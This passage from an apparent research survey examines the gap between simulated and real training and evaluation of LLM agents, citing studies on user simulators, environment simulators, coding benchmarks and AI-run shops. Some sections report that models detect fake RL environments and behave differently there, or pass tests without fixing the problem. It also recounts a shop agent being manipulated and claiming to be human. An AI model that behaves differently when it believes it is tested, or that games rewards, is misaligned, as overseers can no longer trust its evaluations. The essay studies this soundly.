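ThinkingBox, described in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), checks the records instead. Its 507 tasks cover areas such as retail, hospitality, car insurance and internal IT support. Each attempt runs in an isolated session with a language model playing the user, though simulated users make errors of their own. A script then inspects the final state of the database, accepting any valid route to the right result and rejecting wrong, missing or extra changes. For some tasks it also checks the agent's final message.

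Microsoft then used this check as a training reward. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen3.8-27B left the hotel booking alone in all 20 attempts. Kundu and Milletari also ran it 20 times on each benchmark task, and it now succeeded every time on 107 of them, compared with 38 before training. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a Korean summary of the release, adds that the average success rate rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, and that the number of tasks the model passed at least once fell from 453 to 446. Together, the figures divide the 507 tasks as follows:

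| Result over 20 attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every time | 38 | 107 |
| Passed sometimes | 415 | 339 |
| Never passed | 54 | 61 |

The average rose by only nine points, while the number of fully reliable tasks nearly tripled. Training mostly turned occasional success into regular success, and it doesn't seem to have taught the model to do tasks it couldn't do before. The number of tasks it never passed rose, but by little enough to be luck. The choice of training tasks probably contributed to this pattern. According to PyTorchKR, Microsoft ran the untrained model on candidate tasks several times and kept 187 on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. That selection suits GRPO, but it left the hardest tasks out of training.

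How much the 187 training tasks differ from the test is disputed. PyTorchKR notes that Microsoft called the benchmark out-of-distribution (different in kind from the training tasks) in its announcement, while the instructions published with the code placed the tasks in the same workflow domains and made no such claim. Microsoft had not released the 187 tasks, and in late October 2026 a data repository needed for installation would not open, so outsiders could not simply repeat the run. Either way, the gain is in $\psi_s$, the simulated score. An agent that respects approval rules in 20 simulated attempts is more promising than one that breaks them in 15, but nobody has measured $\psi_r$ for this model.

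### Language models that imitate the environment

Writing a fictional company by hand takes a lot of expert time. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, avoid most of that work by having a language model make up the environment's responses. In their system, Simia, a training rollout goes like this:

1. The developer writes a prompt that contains the tools' specifications, the format of their replies and one worked example of a finished task.
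2. The agent calls a tool, for example to look up a customer.
3. OpenAI's o4-mini reads the conversation so far and invents a plausible reply. In one example, the simulating model made up an airline customer's address, date of birth, credit card and membership level.
4. The agent and o4-mini continue until the agent finishes or reaches the limit of 40 rounds.
5. o4-mini reads the transcript and gives a reward of 1 if it judges that the agent completed the task, and 0 if not.

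The customer's details exist only in the text of the conversation, never in a database, and o4-mini has to keep them consistent.

The resulting agents did much better on benchmarks, but most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning. Li, Inan and colleagues first had GPT-5 and o4-mini write tens of thousands of complete transcripts, then trained their own models to imitate the transcripts. On OfficeBench, which tests office tasks involving several applications, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 19.2% at the start, 42.6% after imitation and 49.6% after 64 steps of reinforcement learning in the simulator. On τ²-bench, its scores at the same three stages were 14.7%, 40.1% and 42.8%.

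On OfficeBench they also trained the model in the benchmark's own software, which they call the real environment. The model trained in the simulator did better, scoring 64.7% against 60.8% on tasks with two applications and 34.5% against 28.6% on tasks with three. OfficeBench is itself a simulated environment, so the experiment compares two simulators and doesn't prove that simulation beats reality. The lead is also small, about five tasks in all if the two groups contained 51 and 55 tasks, as the reported percentages suggest.

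The explanation from Li, Inan and colleagues is still plausible. When the agent made a mistake, OfficeBench returned a short, fixed error message, whereas o4-mini would explain what was wrong, for instance that a meeting clashed with the lunch break, so the agent could correct itself and earn the reward. The less accurate simulator may therefore have been better for training, because it gave hints that the original software never gives. An agent could come to rely on such hints, but these results don't suggest that it did, since the test used the original short messages.

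*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DreamGym, which trains a language model to predict how an environment will respond. DreamGym gives this model recorded interactions to consult and generates new tasks that are hard for the current agent. On benchmarks including WebArena, a collection of copied websites, agents trained only on these predictions matched agents trained with GRPO and PPO in the benchmarks' own software.

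### How often the imitation is wrong

A language model that simulates a database can write a convincing reply without working out what the action did. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran 400 tool calls on the real code of 167 small programs, such as a fund manager's ledger or a login system, and recorded what each call returned and changed. They then gave seven leading models the state before the call, the call and the tool's source code, and asked for the reply and a list of changes.

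The models correctly predicted no change 99% to 100% of the time when a call changed nothing, but got the new state exactly right in only 10% to 23% of cases when it changed something. Accuracy ranged from 36% to 72% for calls that made one change, and was 4% or less for every model when a call made five. It doesn't fall steadily as changes increase, because some calls with ten or more are easy to predict. Blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar, for example, repeats the same change ten times.

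The replies were often right even when the state was wrong. On calls with five changes, GLM-5 produced exactly the right reply 90% of the time and the right state 2% of the time. There were 50 such calls, so in at least 44 of them the agent would have received a correct reply while the environment's state was wrong. In the refund case, the simulator might confirm the $40 payment but fail to record it. An agent that checked the order again would find no refund and might pay a second time, and a judge relying on the same faulty state might reward it for doing so.

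The test behind these figures demands an exact match, even though some fields can't be predicted. For example, one call that verifies a one-time password has to record the time on the system clock. All seven models got this wrong, but it hardly matters for most purposes. The models also answered without extended reasoning, whereas Simia uses a reasoning model. On the other hand, the test makes the task easier by giving each model the true state before every call. Simia's simulator has to work out the state from the conversation, so its earlier mistakes can carry over.

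These programs are deterministic, so the total variation distance for a call is the probability that the simulator gets the new state wrong. For calls that change something, this averages between 0.77 and 0.90, which is too large for the simulation lemma to give a useful bound. Yet agents trained on imitated environments do improve on benchmarks, probably because much of what they learn, such as which tool to call and how to fill in its fields, doesn't depend on the hidden state being right. I expect them to do worse on jobs where later steps depend on records that earlier steps changed, as in much business software. Developers can avoid the problem by using ordinary code to maintain the database and a language model only to simulate the customer, as Yao and colleagues did.

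### Invented worlds with known answers

Unlike Surge AI, *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Selvam and colleagues, 2026) gives up almost all realism. Its program invents people, links them at random as relatives and friends, gives them attributes such as hobbies, and writes an article about each one from a fixed template. A grammar then produces questions that require several steps of search, such as "Who is the sister of the friend of the parent of Alice?", with up to seven links in the chain. The program also turns each question into a formal query on the underlying records, which returns every correct answer. Neither people nor language models take part, so the answers are exactly right and new questions cost almost nothing.

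The agent sees only the question. It writes a search query, gets the three closest articles, and continues until it can answer. If there are several correct answers, the reward is an F1 score, which combines precision $p$, the share of the agent's answers that are right, with recall $q$, the share of the right answers that it found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

An agent that names one of two sisters and nobody else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so it earns 0.67.

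Kabra and colleagues trained four small models with GRPO on about 55,000 of these questions, using each question once. They ran every setting twice, using at most two B200 GPUs for two days. They tested the models on six sets of questions, mostly about real topics on Wikipedia. The table shows the average F1 score, in per cent, on three older benchmarks (HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue) and three newer ones (FRAMES and two versions of SynthWorlds).

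| Model | Older, before | Older, after | Newer, before | Newer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.8 | 52.2 | 13.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.6 | 58.5 | 18.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 43.1 | 6.4 | 27.1 |
| Phi-4-mini | 25.3 | 39.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |

Every model improved on every benchmark even though nothing in the invented world is true of the real one, so the agents must have learned something about how to search. The Qwen models learned to make more searches for questions with more links, roughly in proportion, without being rewarded for it. They did equally well in a new invented world of the same size, so they had not just memorised who was related to whom.

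In a more informative experiment, Kabra and colleagues compared training on invented questions with training the same models on 55,000 real questions about Wikipedia as it stood in 2018, using the same training method and search system. On the older benchmarks, which use the same edition of Wikipedia, all four models did better when trained on real questions. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, scored 56.7% with real questions and 52.2% with invented ones. On the newer benchmarks, the advantage of real questions shrank for every model and disappeared for the two Qwen models. The other two models still did at least somewhat better with real data, so the results are more mixed than the claim that invented worlds transfer better suggests.

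Results on the two versions of SynthWorlds suggest why the advantage shrinks. Both versions contain the same questions about the same network of facts, but one uses real names and the other invented ones, so a model can use remembered facts only on the first. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B scored about 8 points higher on the version with real names. Training on real questions widened this gap to 11 points, and training on invented ones closed it. A model trained on real questions seems to learn partly to search and partly to answer from memory. Training in the invented world didn't close the gap for Phi-4-mini, whose lead on real names went from 7.0 to 8.4 points, a change well within the margin of error.

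An agent can answer from memory when the fact is stable, such as the capital of France, but it needs to look up a shop's prices if they change every week. An invented world may be better for training an agent to look things up, because nothing the agent remembers is useful there.

Kabra and colleagues also found a case where extra complexity did harm. They added questions with conditions attached, such as a friend whose hobby is reading. When an attribute was rare, agents could find the right article by pasting the whole question into a single search. Because of this small flaw in the question design, the agents learned to search that way instead of breaking the question into steps, and their performance on real questions suffered.

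This experiment doesn't involve live outcomes in either training condition, though it is sometimes described as a test of simulated against real training. In both conditions, the agent searches a fixed collection of documents and software marks its answer against a key. The conditions differ in where the documents and questions come from. The tests also used fixed collections. Pooling all six collections into one larger, messier index lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score only from 48.4% to 46.5%, which is encouraging, but Kabra and colleagues did not test any agent on the open web.

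Their results suggest that more realism does not always mean better transfer. Training led to gains on other benchmarks both when Surge AI's experts wrote thousands of realistic details and when a program used a few templates. The tasks and models are too different to say which method is better. In both cases, the agent had to carry out many steps in the right order to earn its reward, and that may matter more than realism.

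### Remedies from robotics

Roboticists have three standard ways to reduce the sim-to-real gap, and developers can apply all of them to LLM agents. The first is domain randomisation, which Tobin and colleagues used for their object detector. The developer lists the simulator's settings $\xi$, draws them at random for each rollout, and trains for the best average result:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)} \big[ J(\theta, \xi) \big]$$

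For the refund agent, $\xi$ could include the customer's spelling and patience, the names of the tools, and how often payments time out. An agent trained with the refund tool under fifty different names gains little by relying on any one of them.

This works well for settings that shouldn't affect the agent's decision, but badly for those that determine the right decision. In the invented shop, a refund costs $22 on average and a refusal costs $55 if the customer disputes the charge. Suppose that 60% of refused customers dispute the charge, but the developer doesn't know this and draws the rate uniformly from 5% to 65%. The average rate is then 35%, a refusal costs $19.25 on average, and the agent learns to refuse. If the developer instead uses a range of 20% to 80%, the average rate is 50%, a refusal costs $27.50 on average, and the agent learns to refund. Both ranges include the true rate.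 Unless the conversation gives the agent some clue about which customers will dispute the charge, the policy it learns depends on the range the developer guessed.

The remedy for that is to **fit the simulator to real logs**. Jakobi and colleagues did this when they measured their robot's sensors before simulating them. With $n$ logged transitions, the developer chooses the simulator's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded results as probable as possible:

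$$\hat\phi = \arg\max_\phi \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \hat P_\phi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

If the simulator only has to fit disputes, its dispute rate after a refusal is the share of refused customers in the log who disputed the charge with their bank. But if the shop's staff tended to give in to customers who sounded angry and refused the rest, that rate would be too low for an agent that refuses everyone.

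Liu, Hui and colleagues tried a version of this for simulators made from language models. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 6,230 recorded transitions from programs that were not in their test. It predicted the new state correctly in 45.3% of all cases, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven leading models. For calls that made one or two changes, it was correct 58% of the time, against 50% for the best of the others. Training on real data made a cheap simulator as good as expensive ones, but the main weakness remained, as the model was correct only 2% of the time for calls that made five changes.

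The third remedy is to train the agent in simulation first, then update it on a limited number of real attempts. The case for this order is strongest when the untrained agent almost never succeeds. If it succeeds 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success only 15% of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from the other groups. If simulated training raises the success rate to 30%, more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. Real attempts also cost far more than simulated ones, so it makes sense to save them until the agent has learned the basics. Chen, Zhao and colleagues report that agents which started in DreamGym and continued in a benchmark's own software improved further, with far fewer interactions there than training from scratch would need.

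A short final stage of live training can't fix every error learned in simulation, however. If the refund agent has learned in the simulator to refuse every late request, it will keep refusing in the live stage. The live data will then include no results from granting late requests, so collecting more of it won't help. The developer would have to make the agent grant some late requests at random, or end the simulated stage while the agent still grants some.

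None of the works discussed here trains the same model both on live outcomes and in simulation with equal budgets, which would show most directly how much real performance is lost by using simulation. Kabra and colleagues match the number of questions, but neither of their training sets is live. The OfficeBench comparison and DreamGym's both use benchmark software as the real environment. Such an experiment would also have to define an equal budget, since live training has the advantage of accurate feedback if the number of rollouts is equal, but simulation might get thousands of attempts for each live one if the spending is equal.

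## Measured differences between simulations and real use

Measuring the sim-to-real gap is easier than running that training experiment. A researcher can take a finished agent, replace one simulated part of its test with the real thing, and measure how much the score changes. Researchers have done this most carefully for simulated customers and for the automatic tests that grade code. The evidence on foreign languages, copied websites and whole businesses is less rigorous. Researchers did not train an agent on live outcomes in any of these comparisons.

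### Simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer in τ-bench, Yao and colleagues' customer-service benchmark, with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and gave them the benchmark's instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The participants chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2 until they thought they had finished, then filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. Thirty-one language models also played the same customers, with the same agent and automatic check.

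The agent passed the check in 63.6% of its conversations with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators it did better, and with the easiest it passed 77.8% of the time. For that simulator, the gap is

$$G = 77.8 - 63.6 = 14.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

The sampling error on the human figure is only about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, and the typical simulator was closer to the human figure.

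The transcripts suggest why simulated customers are easier for agents. In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", and when it asked which order, "I am not sure". The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, confirmed the order number and refund method in one message, thanked the agent and finished in three turns. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages, compared with 49.0% for GPT-4o.

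People were also blunter about mistakes than GPT-4o was as a simulated user. When the agent pulled up the wrong flight, one participant repeated that it was the wrong reservation. GPT-4o apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking that didn't match the trip GPT-4o had asked about.

Four of the 31 models were specially trained to imitate users or human conversation, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' failure to follow complicated instructions, so a low success rate doesn't show that a simulated customer is realistic.

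### What the index measures

To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues built a User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four of them cover habits of conversation: style, how much information customers give and when, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. For each habit, the score compares the simulator's rate $M$ with the rate among people, $H$:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

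GPT-4o scores about 48 on politeness, at 49.0% against 15.3%. The fifth score compares the simulator's survey answers with people's. The sixth sorts the tasks into five difficulty bands and compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people in each band.

The three groups of people also differed from each other, so people score 92.7 on the index instead of 100. The best simulator, the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Its six scores show where the difference comes from:

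| Component | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 42.3 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 11.3 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 13.5 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 5.9 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 23.1 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 3.8 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **16.7** |

Style, such as how often a customer uses a dash, accounts for about two-fifths of the shortfall. The agent's success rate is the component closest to the sim-to-real gap as defined earlier. On that component, DeepSeek-V3.1 came within four points of the agreement between groups of people, and GPT-4o came within two. With the right simulator, a developer who only wants to predict how often this agent will pass the check can therefore do better than the index suggests. The other components matter more when an agent is trained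 on the simulated messages, because it learns from every habit the simulator has.

Simulated users are hard to make more realistic through prompting. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, its rate of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% among people. But its rate of expressing doubt rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% among people, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. A developer who uses prompts to vary a simulated customer's patience and spelling, as a form of domain randomisation, may therefore be making it less like real customers without knowing it. Newer and more capable models were not reliably more realistic either, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

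### The database check and the customer's opinion

Zhou and colleagues also asked participants whether the agent had completed their task, and compared the answers with τ-bench's reward. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Their answers to eight survey questions, on topics such as efficiency and whether they would use the agent again, looked almost the same whether the conversation had passed or failed.

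Zhou and colleagues call the reward "orthogonal" to quality as people perceive it. That seems fair for the survey ratings but a little too strong for task success, where they report a Cramér's V of 0.168 (a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1). If the reward and task success were unrelated and the 495 conversations were independent, an association that large would arise by chance about once in a thousand times. The reward does contain some information about what customers think, though very little.

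A shop would also want some of this disagreement. In the kettle example, the late refund pleases the customer but fails the check. Survey participants could report the opposite case, a correct refusal, by answering that policy had prevented the task and the agent had explained this clearly. The check passed 81% of the conversations with that answer.

The answer key is also sometimes wrong. Later audits found errors in the tasks and rewards of this version of τ-bench. These errors shouldn't much affect the comparison between people and simulators, because both did the same tasks. But they do affect how to interpret the 70.6%, since some of the answers marked as failures may have been correct.

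Replacing the database check with a model that plays a satisfied or dissatisfied customer doesn't solve the problem. Compared with people, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher by 55% of the scale and its overall performance higher by 18%, but it was slightly stricter about whether the task was done. Training on those ratings would reward an agent for a manner that people found robotic.

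All these results depend on how well the participants stand in for customers. They were paid to play a part, had none of their own money at stake, and 89% had English as their main language. Zhou and colleagues also kept only conversations that a GPT-5 judge accepted as good role-play, which may have removed some of the most erratic customers. Real customers could be harder to serve for these reasons. They could also be easier, because they know what they bought and don't have to read it off a sheet. The participants talked to only one agent, so the 14-point gap may not hold for others.

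### Requests in other languages

The multilingual tests by Zheng Luo and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues use as their main example, leave the task alone and change the language of the request. All five models make more errors in calling tools in the other three languages than in English:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
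| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

Both the error rates and the ranking of the models change with language. Granite makes the fewest errors in English and GPT-5 nearly the most, but GPT-5 makes the fewest in Chinese, by 12 points. A company that chooses a model using English tests could easily pick the wrong one for Chinese-speaking customers.

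These figures come from a test with altered inputs, so they show how fragile the agents are, not how often they fail with real customers. The effect on a real business depends on who writes in. If one request in ten is in Chinese and the rest are in English, GPT-5's overall error rate rises from 13.5% to 15.0%. The business might not notice that increase, but customers who write in Chinese would, because the agent's error rate is twice as high for them as for customers who write in English.

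The language of the tool descriptions can also affect an agent's success rate. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of customer-service test to Southeast Asian languages, translates three tool descriptions into each added language and leaves the rest in English. The average success rate on a single attempt was 0.68 with English descriptions only and 0.55 with Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Chinese all mixed in. Most of the drop came with the first added language, so mixing languages at all seems to matter more than how many there are.

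This gap may be fairly easy to close once a developer knows about it. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) studied ways to stop models from filling in a tool's fields in the wrong language. Training the model to imitate correct examples reduced the problem substantially, and more complex reinforcement learning added little on their benchmark. Producing the training data did not require real customers' orders to fail. A gap in the observations is mainly hard to notice, because a test written in English will never show it.

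### Code that passes the tests

In simulation, automatic tests determine whether a coding agent has succeeded. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark for coding agents, has 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The agent writes a patch for an issue, and the tests check whether the patch fixes it. In real use, the patch also has to satisfy the project's maintainers, who decide what to merge into the main code.

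METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares SWE-bench test results with maintainers' judgments. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.) METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, hired four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 patches by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch, and they either accepted it or requested changes.

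Maintainers aren't perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into 50%. The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points lower than the rate of passing the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points.

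Some rejected patches were untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other parts of the code, or passed the tests without solving the original problem. An agent trained only on the tests would get full reward for all of them. METR's comparison isolates this error in the reward better than most because it keeps the patches the same and changes only the judge.

METR cautions that the result doesn't show that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would read the maintainer's comments and send a better version. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, on old issues, and the merges were hypothetical. METR found signs that the difference was growing by 9.6 points a year, but counting only models that were the best at their release lowers the estimate to 4.1 points, with a standard error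 of 12.1, which is too uncertain to be evidence of a trend.

The SWE-bench Verified benchmark has turned out to be unreliable. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed to solve and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, this can happen because a project's developers write tests for the particular change they made, and a different change that also works may fail them. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

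METR's estimate of the gap would be too large if the tests were too strict. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, so the true acceptance rate is higher if they would have accepted some of those patches. METR checked 27 issues and found one where a valid patch had failed the tests. Correcting for that rate hardly changed the result, but 27 issues are too few to rule out a rate several times higher. Even a higher rate could not explain why maintainers rejected so many patches that passed.

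The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Hyrax, describes a benchmark by the AI company Cognition that scores whether a maintainer would merge a patch. The best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest subset. That subset is meant to be hard, so the low score is weak evidence about the gap between passing tests and getting merged.

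Maintainers' decisions would also be a noisy reward signal. If maintainers reject a third of the patches their own projects once merged, an agent trained on those decisions would often get no reward for good patches.

### Copied websites

Developers usually train and test browser agents on copies of websites. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues built copies of 11 well-known sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail, with 112 tasks. They fixed the prices, stock and date to make every attempt repeatable. They also logged the agent in beforehand and removed CAPTCHAs. The best model they tested completed 41% of the tasks.

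That figure was measured on copies of websites, and the same agent would probably do worse on live sites, which have obstacles that the copies leave out. Developers can also deliberately make the copies slow or make them return errors, which they can't do on a live site. Measuring the difference properly would require running the same tasks on both, but the stock on a live site changes between attempts, and an agent that makes a mistake may make a real purchase.

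### A simulated shop and real ones

Before testing AI agents in real businesses, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business over a long period. According to an overview by IntuitionLabs, leading models such as Gemini Pro and Grok 4 made thousands of dollars on average, compared with $844 for a human baseline. Results varied between runs, and some runs ended in what the overview calls "meltdowns" as the agent's history grew long.

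Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real deployment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. The shop lost money, and employees persuaded Claude to sell tungsten cubes far below cost. Claude also claimed at one point to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

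The difference between the simulated and real results doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap, because the profitable simulated runs used different models and the real customers were AI company employees who enjoyed tricking the agent. A fair comparison would use the same model, tools and measure of profit in both settings.

The next phase shows that live results can be hard to interpret even on their own. In a second report, also titled *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic says that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared. But by then it had switched to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5), shown the agent what it had paid for each item, given it a web browser, and required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers that last requirement one of the most useful changes. A second agent, appointed as chief executive, cut discounts by about 80% but tripled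 refunds and doubled store credits, so it may not have helped.

Anthropic changed all of this while the shop was running, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Anthropic also notes that its staff had started to get tired of asking for discounts, which would have raised profits even if the agent hadn't improved. Anthropic never trained a model on the shop's results, so the shop's improvement is not evidence about learning from live outcomes.

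The agent remained easy to manipulate. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids this. Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the system, and they got it to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study were polite and would probably not have tried this. Anthropic concluded that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far", partly because real use involves such a variety of unexpected situations.

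In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a physical store, run by an agent called Luna on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 to open the store. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna hired two people and chose the stock, then failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to get one of them to come in at the last minute.

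Accounts of the store's finances conflict. In April, a founder said the store was making a profit (Pena, 2026, *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*). bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, puts the loss at about $13,000 and the sales needed to break even at around $500 a day. Rent alone is about $250 a day. By September, an SFGate headline relayed by Slashdot reported that the store had no customers and was losing money fast. The founder may have meant something narrower by profit, such as sales minus the cost of the goods.

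Even with an agreed figure, it would be hard to judge the agent, because many boutiques run by people lose money in their first year and there is no second store on the same street with a human manager for comparison. Andon Labs also guarantees the employees' pay and steps in when needed, so the agent is partly protected from real-world consequences. The store is more useful as a source of mistakes, such as the missing staff on opening day, that a developer can then add to a simulation. Andon Labs told Observer that it wants to use what it learns to improve its benchmarks.

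### When the model can tell the difference

In all the cases so far, the agent follows the same rule in simulation and in real use, and does worse in real use because the setting is different. A model that can tell a test from real use may follow a different rule in each.

Federico Cassano leads research on Composer 2, the coding model for the AI code editor Cursor. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he says that reinforcement learning (RL) environments have to mimic a user's computer as closely as possible, because the model can sometimes detect a fake one. It then has "different behaviors during RL than in production", and he says it tries tricks that have earned it a better reward in fake environments.

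This is an engineer's remark about one product, and he says "sometimes" without giving a rate. Some of what he describes could also happen without the model sensing that it is in a test. If a fake computer lacks a file that every real one has, the model may act differently because it needs the file. A developer could separate the two explanations by keeping the task the same and changing only something irrelevant to it, such as the computer's name. If the model's behaviour changes, it is responding to that cue.

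A simple model shows why such a response matters. Suppose that the refund agent asks for approval, when the rules require it, at a rate of $a_T$ in sessions it treats as tests and $a_D$ in sessions it treats as real. It treats a share $p_s$ of simulated sessions as tests, and a share $p_r$ of real ones. If the sessions are otherwise alike, its score in simulation is $p_s a_T + (1-p_s)a_D$, its real score is $p_r a_T + (1-p_r)a_D$, and subtracting gives

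$$G = (p_s - p_r)(a_T - a_D)$$

As a hypothetical example, an agent might ask for approval in 98% of the sessions it treats as tests and 80% of the others. If it recognises 90% of simulated sessions and mistakes 10% of real ones for tests, it will ask about 14 percentage points more often in simulation than in real use ($0.8 \times 0.18$). This gap would exist even if the simulator reproduced every payment and customer accurately.

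The simulation lemma doesn't cover a model that recognises tests, because it holds only for a policy that behaves the same way in simulation and in real use. Such a model has the same weights in both settings, but a trivial cue can change its behaviour. Making a simulation more realistic, for example in how payments time out, should steadily narrow an ordinary sim-to-real gap. But if the model can recognise a test from any one of ten cues, removing nine of them may not narrow the gap at all.

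Repeating a sandbox test doesn't help much either in predicting how an agent will behave in real use. If the agent succeeds in 20 out of 20 attempts, the result only shows how it behaves in sessions it treats as tests. Training has the same weakness because the reward mostly applies to behaviour in those sessions, and the improvement may not carry over to others.

The formula also allows a negative gap. An agent that cuts corners in fake environments but works honestly for real users would look worse in a test that caught the shortcuts than in real use. An agent that is careful only in tests is the dangerous case. In both cases, the developer can make the two settings harder to tell apart, as Cursor tries to, or train the agent to behave the same way whether or not it classifies the setting as a test. The developer needs data from real use to check whether either approach has worked.

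### Which gaps are large

The differences that come with numbers are all in the tens of points, but they are differences in different things:

| What is simulated | Difference | What stands in for reality | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Up to 14 points in the agent's success rate | Paid participants playing customers | One study with one agent |
| The language of requests | 15 to 41 points more errors in Chinese than in English | Requests in other languages on a benchmark | Five models, and other studies of related failures |
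| The judge of code | 24 points, or 35 before adjustment | Maintainers' hypothetical decisions | One study, on three projects |
| A small business | No matched figure | Real shops | A few shops, with no human-run store to compare |

The language gap is the largest. It is also the best supported, since *SEATauBench* and Chauhan and colleagues found related failures with different tests, and it seems the easiest to fix. The estimate of the customer gap's size comes from Zhou and colleagues alone. They cite a second study of τ-bench's retail tasks, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) by Preethi Seshadri and colleagues, whose subtitle calls simulated users "unreliable proxies" for human ones. The 24-point gap for code is based on only four maintainers in METR's study, though its direction is unsurprising. Trading has a similar gap between backtests, which replay old prices, and live markets.

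Each study that reports a number also changes only one factor. A real support desk gets vague requests in Chinese while the payment service is timing out, and these problems could make each other worse. The same difficult requests could also fail for several reasons at once, in which case adding the measured gaps together would overstate the total.

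## Resolved forecasts as reward

Forecasting is probably the easiest task to train on real outcomes. An agent states the probability that something will happen by a certain date, the date passes, and the developer looks up whether it happened. Nobody has to simulate the world's response or rate the forecast. The forecast also rarely changes the event, though a famous economist who predicts a bank run may help cause one.

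### The Brier score

To turn a probability and a yes-or-no answer into a reward, developers often use the Brier score:

$$B = (p - y)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the agent reported, and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely confident wrong one scores 1, and an agent that always answers 50% scores 0.25. Lower is better, so the reward is $-B$.

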